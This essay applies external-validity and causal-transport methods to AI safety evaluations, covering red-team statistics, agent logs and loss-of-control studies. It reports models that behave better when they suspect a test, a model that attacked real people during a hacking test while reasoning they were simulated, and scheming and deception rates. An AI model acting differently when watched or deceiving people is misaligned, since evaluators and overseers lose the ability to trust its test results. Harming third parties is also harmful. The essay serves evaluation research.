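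Manski's worst-case method puts bounds on how much poor attendance could have affected the result. Of the 25 people with poor attendance, two in each group succeeded anyway. That leaves 11 people with AI models and 10 without who might have succeeded if they had kept coming. If all 10 would have succeeded and none of the 11, the success rates would be 68.8% with the models and 68.4% without. In the opposite case, they would be 83.1% and 55.3%. The difference is therefore between 0.4 and 27.8 percentage points, leaving sampling error aside, so poor attendance alone could not have reversed the result.

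Applying the trial's results to biological weapons is a much bigger extrapolation. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. People who meant harm might have more time and stronger motives, but they would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial did not include.

Weighting participants by education or experience could correct for some differences between people, but not for differences between models. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and the researchers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when these came out in August, the latter four days before the trial ended. Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A newer model is a different treatment, much like the Kenyan teaching programme when the government ran it instead of a charity. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an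 estimate of the worst-case risk from the most advanced models.

### When the subject notices the test

AI models now pose a version of the problem that Campbell and Stanley called reactive arrangements, where subjects respond to being studied. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran on models before their release. One was an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases in this test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results.

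A model's suspicion that it is being tested biases the results only if it changes the model's behaviour, so the frequency of that suspicion does not measure the bias. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post by cheema, the figure closest to an effect is the share of Anthropic's audit transcripts in which signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. This share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema criticises Anthropic for saying almost nothing about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

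To find out whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary that awareness, as Solomon varied the pretest. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, did this in a study of covert misbehaviour. According to the summary in *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026), models misbehaved more when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested, and less when they introduced it. Awareness therefore affected the test results. Training against covert misbehaviour also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from awareness. The size of the effect may differ in other models and scenarios.

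Without such experiments, people can interpret the same results in opposite ways. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests.

Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss as an artefact of the test. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating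 misbehaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like ordinary use. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of test cases and the developer will accept up to 10% in use. If testing lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, and the developer, relying on the test result, will approve a model that fails the standard.

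They also prove that an overall average cannot reveal the differential. One model might misbehave in every test-like case and never in ordinary use, while another misbehaves half the time in both. An evaluation with equal numbers of each kind of case gives both a score of 50%, however many cases it includes. Bareinboim and Pearl used the same kind of construction to prove that some effects are not transportable.

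### Red-team tests and agent logs

In a red-team test, people or programs deliberately try to make a model produce something harmful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives three conditions for inferring behaviour in use from such a test:

- There are enough prompts to tell a real difference from chance.
- The prompts represent what the model will meet in use.
- Passing reflects a general property of the model, and not just skill at these particular prompts.

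Kaur derives a formula for the first condition. Suppose a test of n independent prompts produces no harmful output. The analyst wants to know whether the true rate of harm is a high value p or a lower, acceptable value q. The clean result multiplies the odds of the high rate by

[(1 − p) / (1 − q)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts, p = 1% and q = 0.5%, the likelihood ratio is 0.07, so the clean result is strong evidence for the lower rate. With p = 0.1% and q = 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so the clean result is hardly any evidence. For rare catastrophic harms, no practical number of fixed prompts would be enough to distinguish the two rates.

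But this is ordinary sampling theory, which covers only the step from a sample to the distribution it came from. External validity concerns the second and third conditions, which the formula doesn't cover. Even the first condition becomes doubtful if a model detects the test, because the prompts are then no longer independent, and a thousand refusals could all result from a single inference that it is being watched.

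AI agents carry out long tasks by using tools, and they leave detailed logs of what they did. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should read these logs instead of only counting successes. They cite Campbell and Stanley for the distinction between internal and external validity, but they change its meaning. For them, a test has internal validity if the score reflects the agent's real capability, so a test lacks it when the agent looks up the answers online. Shadish, Cook and Campbell would call this a failure of construct validity, since the test measures something other than what its name suggests.

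Evaluators can use logs to find test scores that are too low or too high. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, Kirgis and colleagues found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had caused an underestimate of nearly 50% in how reliably agents succeed over repeated attempts. On external validity, they cite a finding that software project maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass a well-known programming benchmark. Because logs from a test record only behaviour in the test, evaluators can use them to learn why a score may not carry over to real use, but not how often the agent will fail there.

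### Mostly the vocabulary

These papers take more from Campbell than from Heckman, Manski or Pearl. The guidelines mention "transport analyses" as a way to extend a trial's result, but concentrate on how to design and report trials. Vishwarupe and colleagues come closer to the formal work. They treat the rate of a harmful behaviour in the test as an upper limit on its rate in use if the evaluator knows that testing makes the behaviour more common. This is a monotonicity assumption like Manski's. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, cite both Manski and Pearl. Where the evidence leaves a range of possible values, they want regulators to ask whether an action would be justified across the whole range.

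A transport formula could use test results to estimate how often a model deceives people in ordinary use. Suppose the model deceives people in 2% of cases when it suspects a test, and in 12% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of test cases and 1% of ordinary ones, deception will appear in 3% of test cases. Reweighting to the conditions of ordinary use gives 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 12% = 11.9%. The calculation has the same form as the one for the cholesterol drug, with suspicion in place of cholesterol.

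Some of the necessary data exist. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a programming benchmark, but under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

The formula also requires that no unmeasured factor affects both suspicion and behaviour. This assumption is doubtful because the scenarios most likely to elicit misbehaviour may also look the most artificial. Limited overlap is another problem. If a model suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 cases, only the 40 cases without suspicion remain to represent almost all of ordinary use. Experiments that vary the model's awareness of being tested help with both problems, provided that the intervention doesn't change its behaviour in other ways.

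### Does open-ended use have a target population?

Weights and transport formulas require a target population. A job-training programme has one, but people use the same AI model to write poems, repair software and plan experiments, and they keep finding new uses. A critic can therefore object that nobody can say which uses a test should represent. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this objection for some tests. A competitive benchmark or a made-up red-team scenario may have no counterpart in ordinary use, and they then classify claims about ordinary use as undetermined.

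One response is to make narrower claims. Mukundan and colleagues want an institution to state the specific claim it relies on, the evidence for that claim, and the people and setting the claim covers. An employer that screens applicants with AI can do this, although it sees later performance only for the people it hired, which is the selection problem Heckman described. A company deciding whether to release a general-purpose model can't narrow its claim so easily.

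The company could instead sample real conversations and treat such conversations as the target population. This population is defined, but it includes only past uses. Rare and harmful uses may hardly appear in the sample, and a new model may attract new uses.

Some useful claims don't require a target population. If testers can reproduce a single harmful output, they have shown that the model can produce it. Mook defended experiments that likewise show only what can happen. Failing to find a harmful output doesn't show that the model can't produce one.

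External validity is hardest to establish for the most serious risks. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of properties that could lead to people losing control of AI, such as strategic deception and the ability to self-replicate. None had high external validity. The studies covered models only up to mid-2025, but testing newer models would not remove the main obstacle. Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to run a realistic enough test of the most dangerous properties. It would be irresponsible, for example, to let a model try to spread across real computer networks to see whether a laboratory result holds there.
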